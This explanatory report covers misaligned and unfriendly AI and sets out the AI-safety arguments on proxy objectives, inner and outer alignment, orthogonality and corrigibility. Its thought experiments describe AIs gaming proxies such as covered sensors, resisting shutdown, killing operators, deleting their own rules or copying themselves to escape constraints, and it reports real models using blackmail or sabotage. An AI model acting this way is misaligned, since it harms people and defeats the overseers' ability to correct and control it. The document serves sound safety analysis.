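# Unfriendly and misaligned AI: the case that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong objective and resist correction

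## What unfriendly and misaligned AI mean

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) pursues objectives other than those its designers or users intended. Unfriendly AI is an older term, from 2001, for an advanced AI whose actions harm people. Both terms are used in the debate about superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses people in all important intellectual abilities.

Many advocates of AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI from doing harm, describe roughly the same scenario. Developers build a superintelligence that pursues the objective they gave it, or one it picked up in training, and that objective leaves out much of what people care about. The superintelligence harms people because they stand in its way, or because they cause the problem its developers told it to solve, and it resists attempts to switch it off. The worst outcome is an existential catastrophe,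 meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. No superintelligence exists yet, so the case for this scenario has to rest on argument, mathematics and the behaviour of weaker systems.

### Utility, maximisers and proxies

Much of the vocabulary comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. ("Agent" here means anything that chooses between actions.) Since an action can usually lead to several outcomes, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

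$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a city puts a maximiser in charge of air quality and defines its utility as the number of points the pollution reading falls. The machine can reroute traffic, with an 80% chance of a 50-point fall and a 20% chance of no change. Or it can cover the sensors, with a 95% chance of a 60-point fall and a 5% chance that someone notices and uncovers them, leaving the reading unchanged.

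- Reroute traffic: 0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 0 = 40
- Cover the sensors: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 57

The machine calculates correctly when it covers the sensors. The sensor reading is a proxy objective, a measurable goal used in place of what people actually want. The utility function doesn't include clean air itself, so cleaner air alone adds nothing to the machine's score. Making the machine more intelligent doesn't help, because it would find better ways to lower the reading.

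In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described misalignment as satisfying the letter of the law but not its spirit, and compared it to the behaviour of corporations. Society wants corporations to provide useful goods and services, but that is hard to write down as an instruction, so the working rule is to maximise profit within the law. The rule works reasonably well, but it also leads to monopolies and pollution, and some firms lobby to change the law itself. Bengio thinks more powerful corporations are more likely to find such loopholes.

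A utility function is a way of describing choices, and a trained AI system need not contain one anywhere in its code. How closely real systems resemble utility maximisers is an open question, and much of the mathematics depends on the answer.

### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

"Unfriendly AI" is the older term and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He capitalised "Friendly" to mark it as a technical term for outward behaviour, and said explicitly that it did not require copying the human instinct for friendship.

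His glossary applied "unFriendly" to any AI built without Friendly design principles and to any AI whose Friendliness had failed catastrophically. Taken literally, this makes a carelessly built AI unFriendly before it has done anything. The simpler sense, which refers to harmful actions, is the one that lasted.

Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful in 2001. He expected even a hurried project to need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for Friendliness as for the rest of the AI. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's long statement of its position, says the field is nowhere near being able to give a superintelligence worthwhile goals. Part of the difference is that Yudkowsky was imagining programmers who design a goal system by hand, whereas developers today train large neural networks whose inner workings they mostly cannot read.

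Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The same participant recalled that Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had suggested the word, but Russell denied coining the name when another participant asked him in person. In a second thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a user called davidad traced "the value alignment problem" to an essay Russell wrote in November 2014, but also found "value alignment" in a conference paper from 2002. He said the newer term took off in 2018, with a newsletter and a research forum that both had "alignment" in their names. The older wording remained in use for a while, and Yudkowsky was still writing "Unfriendly AI" in an exchange that Caplan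 (2016) reproduced on his economics blog.

An AI is unfriendly if its effects on people are bad, and misaligned if its goals differ from what somebody intended. An AI that faithfully helps a murderer is aligned with its user but unfriendly to everyone else. If designers wanted candour and their AI flatters its users instead, it is misaligned, though the harm is usually minor. Some definitions of misalignment also try to cover harm to others. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as ASIS International quotes it, calls systems misaligned if their goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly", which would include the murderer's assistant.

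Bengio's term "potentially rogue AI" overlaps with both unfriendly and misaligned AI. He defines it as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The definition depends on the size of the possible harm, regardless of where the goal came from, so it includes a machine that a genocidal person builds on purpose and that does exactly what its owner wants. He considers this the fastest route to a rogue AI once people know how to build one. The scenario in this report is narrower because nobody wants the result.

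### Why advocates deny that the danger is malice

From the start, Yudkowsky and his colleagues rejected the idea from films that machines would turn on humanity out of resentment or a wish to rule. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, attributes human hostility to complex machinery that evolution built into human brains. There is no reason for that machinery to appear in software unless someone puts it there. The same is true of kindness, so advocates conclude that an AI would by default be neither hostile nor kind.

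The best-known statement of this point is in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". (The 2001 glossary had already described an AI taking humanity apart "for spare atoms".) The machine he described had molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. People would survive only if the goal specifically provided for them. The air-quality machine is a smaller example of the same problem. If human survival appears nowhere in its utility function, it will choose any other use of the same matter that scores even slightly higher. MIRI compares this indifference to that of builders towards the crabgrass on a construction site.

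The argument requires an AI with a goal that gives people no weight, an unlimited use for matter, and enough power to act on both. The AI need not be malicious. A machine whose only goal was to paint one car green and then stop would have little use for anyone's atoms. Caplan, arguing with Yudkowsky, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but one can accept that without accepting the rest of the argument.

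### Two ways an objective goes wrong

People may specify the wrong objective, as they did with the sensors and as characters usually do in stories about wishes. The problem of choosing the right objective is called outer alignment. MIRI worries that human values are too complex to write down in full, and that a powerful system given only some of them would violate the others. A common example is an AI that sets out to fix the climate by killing people.

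Training may also instil an objective that nobody specified. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a chosen goal into the system. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in the situations that training covers. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet people did not end up caring about spreading their genes for its own sake. They developed other desires, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good enough guide to nutrition until junk food was invented. An AI could likewise acquire a substitute for the intended goal that produces the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour later.

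MIRI regards inner alignment as the more fundamental difficulty. It believes developers are nowhere near being able to cause a "be careful what you wish for" disaster, since they cannot yet reliably make an AI pursue any particular wish. By MIRI's account, the classic thought experiments, in which the machine does exactly what its makers told it to do, illustrate the less likely route to disaster.

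### The scenario as a chain of claims

*The Problem* sets out the pessimist case as a series of claims, which come down to these:

1. AI will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
3. The goals will be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

MIRI adds the policy claim that governments can still prevent all this by halting development. The fourth claim also contains the claim that people could not stop the machine, which is worth considering separately because quite different evidence bears on it.

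Someone who gives each of the five claims a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An overall chance of 90% requires about 98% for each claim. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act, so it must either be very sure of every claim or think extinction could happen in many other ways.

MIRI supports the claim about AI passing human level with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human. Brains are also much slower than computer chips, and developers can enlarge a computer far more easily than evolution could enlarge a skull. The main evidence on passing human level is forecasts and surveys of researchers, because thought experiments and theorems about agents assume that a very capable machine already exists.

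How quickly AI would far surpass people is disputed even among those who take the danger seriously. *The Problem* asserts that AI vastly outstrips people at a skill almost as soon as it can manage the skill. In the LessWrong comments, one critic replied that this was false for chess, mathematics and writing code, and a defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. The critic thought this mattered because, if AIs roughly as good as people at research and programming exist for three years before far better ones arrive, people can study them and put them to work on safety. The critic judged takeover about three times less likely in that case. Another commenter replied by comparing AI to a dragon. However slowly it grows, the lessons its owners learned when it was a harmless baby have to hold the first time it is big enough to burn down the city.

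MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish meets this definition because it finds another plan when one is blocked. MIRI expects any AI that can finish long, difficult projects to do the same, because such projects keep running into obstacles. Theorems about switching agents off generally assume much more than this, often that the agent is a full maximiser. Incidents with AI agents in real use are more direct evidence of how persistently current systems pursue a task.

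Experiments bear most directly on the claim that an AI's goals will be wrong. Researchers can train a system and compare the goals it pursues with the ones they intended. These experiments cannot show what a superintelligence would pursue. That question requires philosophical argument, particularly about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is false, a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out better goals for itself.

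Nobody can test whether a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal, so the evidence for that claim is of a different kind. MIRI expects such a system to take the resources people live on, remove people as possible rivals, or make the Earth uninhabitable with waste heat from its industry. Thought experiments illustrate these outcomes, but the reasons for expecting them are philosophical arguments, chiefly instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful.

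The remaining claim, that people could not stop a misaligned AI, is partly about its motive to resist and partly about its ability. KurzweilAI's article illustrates the motive with an AI whose fixed goal is to paint cars green, in a factory that decides it wants red ones. The AI predicts that it would paint fewer cars green if its goal were changed, so it resists the change. MIRI extends this argument to being switched off, which would also interfere with almost any goal. The 2001 article proposed that designers could avoid this resistance by making the AI treat its goals as uncertain and open to correction by its programmers. This was an early version of what researchers now call corrigibility, the property of tolerating or assisting attempts to correct, alter or switch off the system. Researchers study the question of motive through theorems and proposed designs, working out when an agent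 would resist and whether a different design would not.

MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as having, at a minimum, the ability of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, completing about two centuries of thinking a week. In 2001 Yudkowsky was already assuming that nobody could forcibly constrain an advanced AI, but he called the assumption "conservative", in the way an engineer designs a bridge for a heavier load than it is likely to carry. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* now forecasts that attempts to restrain a superior intelligence are prone to fail. A forecast needs more support than a precautionary assumption does, and there is little evidence for this one beyond expert judgement.

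Experiments and incidents can at least show whether present systems try to get around human control. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places the known cases in a grey area between unintentional harm and persistent harmful goals. Some models have used blackmail or sabotage as a means to another end. CSIS says it is still unproven that a model can develop a stable objective that makes undermining human control a lasting goal rather than a tactic for a particular situation.

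## Thought experiments in which the AI removes the people

These thought experiments assume a very capable machine with a fixed objective, something nobody has yet observed. The question is which plan would best serve that objective. In the best-known stories, that plan kills people. The reasons differ from story to story, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about another.

### People as the cause of the problem

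Bengio imagines that people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that decimates the human population. He says it does this because the instructions were not clear enough about what counted as harm and because people are "actually the main obstacle" to fixing the climate crisis.

The second reason sets this story apart because the objective itself rewards the deaths. Human activity produces the emissions, so any plan that leaves fewer people scores well on emissions. The machine doesn't need to want resources or its own survival. Even if people had asked it only to cut emissions by half, killing half of them would be one way to do it.

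Elon Musk gave a shorter version at a *Vanity Fair* conference in October 2014. An AI whose only function is to get rid of spam email might work out that the best way to do so is to get rid of humans, since they send it. The silly example is useful partly because it contrasts a trivial benefit with human extinction.

The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, imagines an AI told to cure cancer. The AI judges plans by three sensible criteria: how much cancer remains, how quickly the result comes, and how likely the plan is to work. Medicines take years to develop, cure only some cancers and may fail. Launching every nuclear missile would end cancer today, with near certainty, by killing everyone, so it scores best on all three criteria. The designers had thought about trade-offs, but they included no criterion for whether the patients survive.

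A critic could fairly reply that these objectives are just badly worded, since all of them tell the machine to reduce something that people produce or carry. If the designers asked instead for as many living people without cancer as possible, the nuclear plan would come last. But that objective would also reward breeding as many people as possible in whatever conditions keep them alive, which the designers didn't want either.

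### People as material, test subjects and bystanders

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. People die because their bodies are usable matter, as in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms. They don't cause a shortage of paperclips, and killing them would not in itself produce any.

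The thought experiment depends on a goal that is never fully met. The *Superintelligence FAQ* calls such goals open-ended and contrasts "find as many digits of pi as you can within one year" with "find the first one hundred digits of pi". Suppose a machine with the first goal can calculate one trillion digits in the year on its own hardware. It could instead spend a month trying to take over a supercomputer that runs two hundred times as fast. If it succeeded, it could calculate about 183 trillion digits in the remaining eleven months. Even if failure meant ending the year with no digits, the attempt would have the higher expected utility whenever its chance of success was above about 0.55%. By the same arithmetic, the machine would then do better by taking over every other computer, and after that by taking over the people who could build more.

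Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that closed-ended goals are less safe than they look. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips still can't be completely sure, after the millionth, that it counted correctly. A maximiser with nothing else to gain would keep recounting and building better equipment to recount with, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has met the goal. Yudkowsky had considered the other possibility in 2001, in which a machine fulfils a goal that no later event can undo. The machine would then place no value on its own continued existence, and he thought it might stop acting, pursue a leftover subgoal, or act at random. Which outcome to expect depends on whether the machine can ever be certain that it has met its goal, and a machine that reasons with probabilities normally can't.

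A small penalty for using matter or energy would stop the recounting, though, since the gain from the thousandth check is minute. Yudkowsky wrote that the benefit of converting the entire solar system might be "extremely minor", and that the machine would still prefer to do it if its goals gave no weight to how things were arranged before. So the conclusion holds only if the machine gives the existing world exactly zero weight. If it gives the existing world even a little weight, the goals that remain dangerous are those where more matter keeps bringing large gains, as it does with paperclips.

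In Bengio's version, the goal that people set hardly matters. To achieve it, an AI decides it needs more computing power and uses most of the planet as computing infrastructure, which "incidentally could destroy humanity".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives another example in *Human Compatible* (2019). People ask an AI to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. This AI needs people alive for the trials, whereas the AI in the *Superintelligence FAQ* received almost the same request and killed them at once. Something goes wrong in both stories, but they differ too much to help predict what would go wrong in practice.

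Russell's other AI has the job of making the oceans less acidic. It develops a catalyst for a very fast reaction between the sea and the air, which restores the water's chemistry but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. They die as a side effect, not because the AI has a use for them or because they are in its way. Limiting the AI's ambition would not have helped, because its goal was already limited to restoring the water's chemistry. This is also the least exotic of the stories, because similar things have happened. Leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer both solved the problem their inventors were working on, but harmed something the inventors were not measuring. People found out in time to change course, which they could not do with Russell's catalyst.

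### The drone and its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a conference of the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. He described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator had the final say on each strike. Sometimes the operator said no, which cost the drone points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose it points. It destroyed the communications tower instead, so the operator's orders could no longer reach it.

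The society's published summary presented this as a simulated test, and news outlets around the world reported it that way, but no such test took place. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. The story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but the drone story, like the paperclip maker, is hypothetical and is not evidence of how any actual system behaves.

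The story is useful as a thought experiment because the drone kills its operator for having a veto. If the operator had no say over the strikes, the drone would have no reason to act against them. The outcome also depends heavily on the scoring rule. The drone earned points for destroying a site whether or not anyone had approved the strike. If a site counted only after the operator explicitly approved the strike, killing the operator or cutting the link would earn nothing, but the drone might still have reason to deceive or pressure the operator into approving.

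Bengio's military example is vaguer. An AI ordered to destroy the enemy's computer systems works out that it needs more experience and data, comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles, and acts in ways its commanders never intended. As in the drone story, the AI has a legitimate order to destroy something, so a blanket rule against destruction can't serve as a safeguard.

### Why advocates distrust patching

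Advocates of AI safety tend to think that the natural response to all these stories, forbidding whatever went wrong, will not work. An invented example shows why. A government puts a maximiser in charge of climate policy and scores each plan by the percentage of emissions it would cut. The designers have two plans in mind. Clean energy would cut emissions by 80%, and removing the people would cut them by 99%. Seeing the danger, they add a penalty for killing.

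- No penalty: clean energy 80, removing the people 99
- A 10-point penalty: clean energy 80, removing the people 89
- A 30-point penalty: clean energy 80, removing the people 69

The first patch is too small, because removal is 19 points ahead and the penalty has to be larger than that. The second is large enough. But the machine is not restricted to the plans its designers had in mind, and it finds a third, which is to prevent all future births. That plan kills nobody and so incurs no penalty. It cuts emissions by 95% in the long run, beats clean energy by 15 points, and leaves the world just as empty. (Had anyone thought of it earlier, they would have noticed that it already came first under the 10-point penalty.)

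The designers could easily rule out killing by setting the penalty at a thousand points. But a penalty covers only the acts they thought to describe, and a maximiser takes the best plan that falls outside the description. If they penalise preventing births, the highest-scoring plan might then be a campaign that persuades people not to want children, or a change to the way the government measures emissions.

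A more capable machine makes this worse because it searches through more plans. Suppose fifty harmful plans would score above 80, and the designers have an independent 95% chance of foreseeing and penalising each one. The chance that they catch all fifty is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, at least one harmful plan still scores higher than clean energy.

Treating the dangerous plans as independent favors the pessimist, because one broad rule can exclude several at once. A heavy penalty for any plan that leaves fewer people alive in a hundred years than there would otherwise have been rules out the virus, the missiles and the ban on births. The *Superintelligence FAQ* argues that broad rules can permit too much or forbid too much. An order to cure cancer "without killing any humans" arguably permits releasing a virus, because the virus does the killing. An order to cure it without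 causing anyone to die rules out real cures too, because among a million patients whose lives are saved, somebody will go on to commit a murder. The second example is a bit strained, since courts decide every day which deaths a person caused without having perfect definitions. But as the *FAQ* points out, courts use common sense, which the machine in the story lacks. Whether a superintelligence would also lack it, or would understand perfectly well what people meant and do something else anyway, is a separate philosophical question.

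The *FAQ* also describes designers who order an AI to cure cancer and add a rule against killing. The AI reprograms itself to delete the rule. When the designers forbid that, it installs a copy of itself, without the rule, on another computer. When they forbid that too, it searches for other loopholes and will work on medicines only if it finds none.

This argument works against only some patches. In the emissions example, the 30-point penalty is part of the utility function. If the machine considers deleting the penalty and then killing everyone, it evaluates that plan with its current function, which still subtracts 30 points for the killing, so deleting the penalty gains it nothing. The same is true of building a copy without the penalty, as long as the function also penalizes the machine for what its copies do. The escapes in the *FAQ* work only against a rule outside the AI's goals,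 "a rule it doesn't understand or appreciate", so only the loopholes threaten both kinds of patch.

If the designers give up on rules and tell the AI to cure cancer in the way its programmer wants, the *FAQ*'s reasoning implies that the quickest plan is to manipulate the programmer into wanting a nuclear war. An order to make people happy has a similar problem. Jeremy Bentham held that morality was about maximising pleasure, and later philosophers objected that his theory would favour kidnapping people and electrically stimulating their brains. Most of Bentham's followers dropped that version of the theory, but a machine would carry it out. The *FAQ* answers "Maybe" to the question of whether it would work to have the AI follow what people want today, before it has had a chance to influence them. The remaining worries are that this proposal might contain an unnoticed flaw, would be very hard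 to turn into code, and would give enormous power to whoever's wishes the AI followed.

Engineers routinely patch software, and most of it improves as a result. This works because the failures show up, people survive to report them, and the program doesn't interfere with the repair. If officials read each climate plan before the machine carried it out, they would reject "prevent all births." The case against patching is therefore strongest when a machine acts without review or makes plans people can no longer follow, and when its first serious failure would leave nobody to fix it.

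### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

One of the oldest of these stories involves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The hypothesis bears on how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described an AI that is asked to solve it. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to do computation, and exterminates humanity in the process. He called this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea, in slightly different wording, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

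In 2001, Yudkowsky was also optimistic about this scenario, and he brought it up mainly to say that competent designers had little to fear from it. He saw two ways the catastrophe could happen.

The first is an honest mistake. The AI has good overall goals and is working on the hypothesis because somebody asked it to, but it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that dismantling the solar system would be bad for that person. Yudkowsky compared this to putting on your shoes before your socks. It would help to have a crude check that counts how many grams of matter an action affects and, if the number is large, uses more computing power to examine the consequences. He also expected such mistakes to become rarer as the AI became more intelligent, since an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see the objection. If these errors were a serious problem, developers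 would see plenty of harmless ones in the laboratory first.

The second way is to make solving the hypothesis the AI's direct goal, and perhaps its only one. He wrote that this "would require sheer gibbering stupidity", along with total recklessness. The programmers want a proof as a means to other things. If they make it the AI's ultimate goal, they leave out all of that context, including the fact that a proof needs somebody to report it to, and that nobody wants one "badly enough to kill six billion people to get it". He noticed a subtler form of the same mistake among people who worried about controlling AIs. They tended to take something they wanted as a means to something else and make it the AI's supreme goal, believing this was safer.

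Pessimists have come to doubt both reassurances. The laboratory warnings belong to the first route, and the *Superintelligence FAQ* gives a reason why they might not come. An AI of human ability that is told to cure cancer will do medical research because it has no better option, and its developers will see a diligent researcher. It could kill all the patients only once it became much more powerful, and nothing in its earlier behaviour would have revealed that it preferred to. As for the second route, the stupidity of such a goal offers protection only if programmers choose what the AI pursues. If MIRI is right that they can't yet do so reliably, an AI could end up with a goal this narrow even though nobody picked it.

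### The proof of November 2026

In one thought experiment, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. No such catastrophe occurred when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof, which he announced on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate checks on its 175,187 files, and all four finished the next day without errors. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*.

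Williams (2026) remarked on the coincidence in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, noting that Bostrom had also used the hypothesis in his 2014 book and that it had since acquired "totemic significance" in the AI world. But the proof did not test the story, which requires a system whose sole goal is to prove the hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, he supplied the initial line of attack, combining two ideas from a much simpler setting, and guided the work to the right place to apply them before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. An earlier attempt makes the difference clearer. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, a team at Anthropic had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, but it soon gave up and turned to a related question, which a system with only that goal would not have done. Claude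 then raised the proportion of zeros known to lie where the hypothesis puts them from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

People disagree about whether the proof is a sign that dangerous AI is close. Yudkowsky thinks it is. In a post quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", the one mathematical result that people had named in advance. After earlier results, one could still ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He expects the methods behind this proof to work on anything that developers can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is well short of weapons grade, though the same production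 line may be able to reach that level.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. He argues that mathematical ability has a lot in common with the ability to do AI research, and fears that AI could start to improve itself within months. He reports that only days earlier, the central estimate for a proof of the hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. Some people suggested that the problem must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares of MIRI granted the point and replied that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might be easier than expected too.

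Josh Snider (2026) answered Yudkowsky's post and others like it in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, posted on LessWrong three days after the announcement. He agrees that very powerful AI is coming soon but denies that the proof makes catastrophe more likely. AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world, and he calls this order lucky because the companies were training for both. Pessimists had also predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour did not, and he thinks this didn't happen. Claude kept at an extremely long task without persuading Alpöge to try something easier, and nothing suggested that it had broken into a university's computers to look for somebody else's solution. He hopes that an AI that can work through 175,000 files of proof might do the same for research on making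 AI safe.

Snider says he is more confident that the gloomy reaction is overdone than he is of his other claims, which readers challenged. One asked what "broad real-world autonomy" meant and how research differed from it. It is a good question, because Snider himself describes Claude as something you can leave unsupervised on your computer for weeks, and other AI agents had already overstepped badly in 2026 while working on their own. Another commenter, Random Developer, thought everything depended on how hard alignment is. If it is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. If it is far harder, or if no lasting form of it exists, the world has gained a superb assistant for building more powerful AI without any way to make that AI safe.

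Yudkowsky's remark about testing adds to this second worry. A researcher can use Lean to check immediately whether a proof is valid, so Claude would have gained nothing by submitting a false one and gave up little by behaving well. Nobody has an equivalent tool for checking whether a superintelligence will behave well. If AI improves fastest at whatever people can check, it may speed up capabilities research much more than safety research, and Snider's plan depends on faster safety research. Both sides would be disappointed if, as Williams suggests is possible, the kind of intelligence that proves the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and the same models struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

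Mowshowitz responded to the lack of a disaster with the heading "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", though a day later he also gave thanks that humanity did not yet seem doomed. The heading is right about anyone who thought this particular project was fairly safe. Suppose you give the pessimists a 50% chance of being right about AI in general, and suppose that even if they are right, the project had only a 2% chance of ending in disaster. Surviving it should lower your 50% to about 49.5%. People who expected AI to become dangerous once it could produce the proof have more to revise. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, whom Häggström quotes, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". If you had taken that to mean an even chance of disaster, the same calculation would lower your 50% to 33%.

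### From a flawed objective to a real machine

These thought experiments work as counterexamples. Someone proposes an objective they believe is safe, and the story describes a plan that satisfies it perfectly and kills everyone. That refutes the proposal even if nobody ever builds the machine, which is why the emissions example could use invented scores. Readers can also replace paperclips with their own objective and check whether a plan that kills everyone would satisfy it.

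Whoever tells one of these stories chooses an objective because it has a gap, gives the machine the power to carry out its plan, and leaves out anyone who might have read the plan first. A hundred such stories would therefore be no better evidence than one of how often, or how badly, real objectives fail. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann story is so persuasive because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, already knows that the AI is behaving badly, which gives the story its emotional force. He found this encouraging because people plainly have the knowledge needed to reject the plan, and if designers could build an AI that fully understood that knowledge, they might not need to compromise on anything.

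A thought experiment also cannot show that anyone will build a maximiser with such a goal. Bengio claims only that a rogue AI "could be built". He thinks it might happen because companies in fierce competition and armed forces preparing for cyberwar may find that giving AI systems more autonomy makes the systems stronger.

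## Arguments that a superintelligence would have the wrong goal and defend it

The thought experiments assume that a machine has a terrible goal and will do anything to achieve it. Philosophers have tried to work out whether a real superintelligence would be like that. They usually begin with the most common reaction to the paperclip maker, that such an intelligent machine couldn't have such a stupid goal.

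### Could a superintelligence want only paperclips?

A superintelligence could in principle have the wrong goal, as Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals are the two axes of a graph, you can move along either one without moving along the other.

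By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant poisoner can have as much of it as a brilliant doctor. He takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own future pain in the usual way unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be superb at planning. (He would presumably be very good at booking his dental work for Tuesdays.)

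David Hume's theory of motivation gives the thesis some support. Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an AI could learn every truth about morality and have no motive to act on any of them. But the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong. Perhaps moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, but a strong enough desire for paperclips outweighs them. Or a machine might become extremely good at planning without acquiring those beliefs.

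Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post introducing their paper, sets out the two premises they examine: that a superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control, and that it could have almost any goal. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to question one's own goals, while the second is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to ends. A machine intelligent enough to escape human control might therefore recognize that a goal such as making paperclips is not worth pursuing.

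*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that machines able to reconsider their goals would still act on their current ones, whether original or revised. Reconsidering a goal doesn't guarantee a better one. An AI that asks whether it should make paperclips needs some standard to judge by, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will conclude that it should make them.

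The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it would still be true if every superintelligence anyone ever built were kind. To argue that superintelligence would be dangerous, pessimists also need a reason to expect bad goals. Bostrom suggested that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. This was a natural view in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing the goal as code, because pi has a short definition and welfare doesn't. It is less obvious for systems that developers train on human writing, since nobody knows how to train a neural network to care only about pi, either.

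### Why a nearly right goal might not be good enough

The usual reason for expecting bad goals is that human values are complicated. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) adds that people can't see this complexity just by looking inward. Someone listing their values might name happiness, freedom and health but forget something they take for granted. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* gives the example of boredom. An AI that had learned every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

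Whether one omission ruins everything depends on how the parts of human values fit together. Suppose a machine divides 100 hours of people's time between rest and company, and its designers told it only about rest. It assigns all 100 hours to rest. Here are three ways people might really value the result:

- Either can replace the other (rest + company): the machine's plan scores 100, as does every other plan.
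- Each matters less the more you have (√rest + √company): an even split scores about 14.1 and the machine's plan scores 10.
- Both are essential (√(rest × company)): an even split scores 50 and the machine's plan scores 0.

The argument for catastrophe relies on the third case. Omitting some values does seem to leave a future with little worth. Most people would see little value in a future full of art and scientific discovery if nobody was conscious to enjoy it. But many other omissions would make the future worse without making it worthless, and the complexity of human values doesn't establish how many omissions fall into each group.

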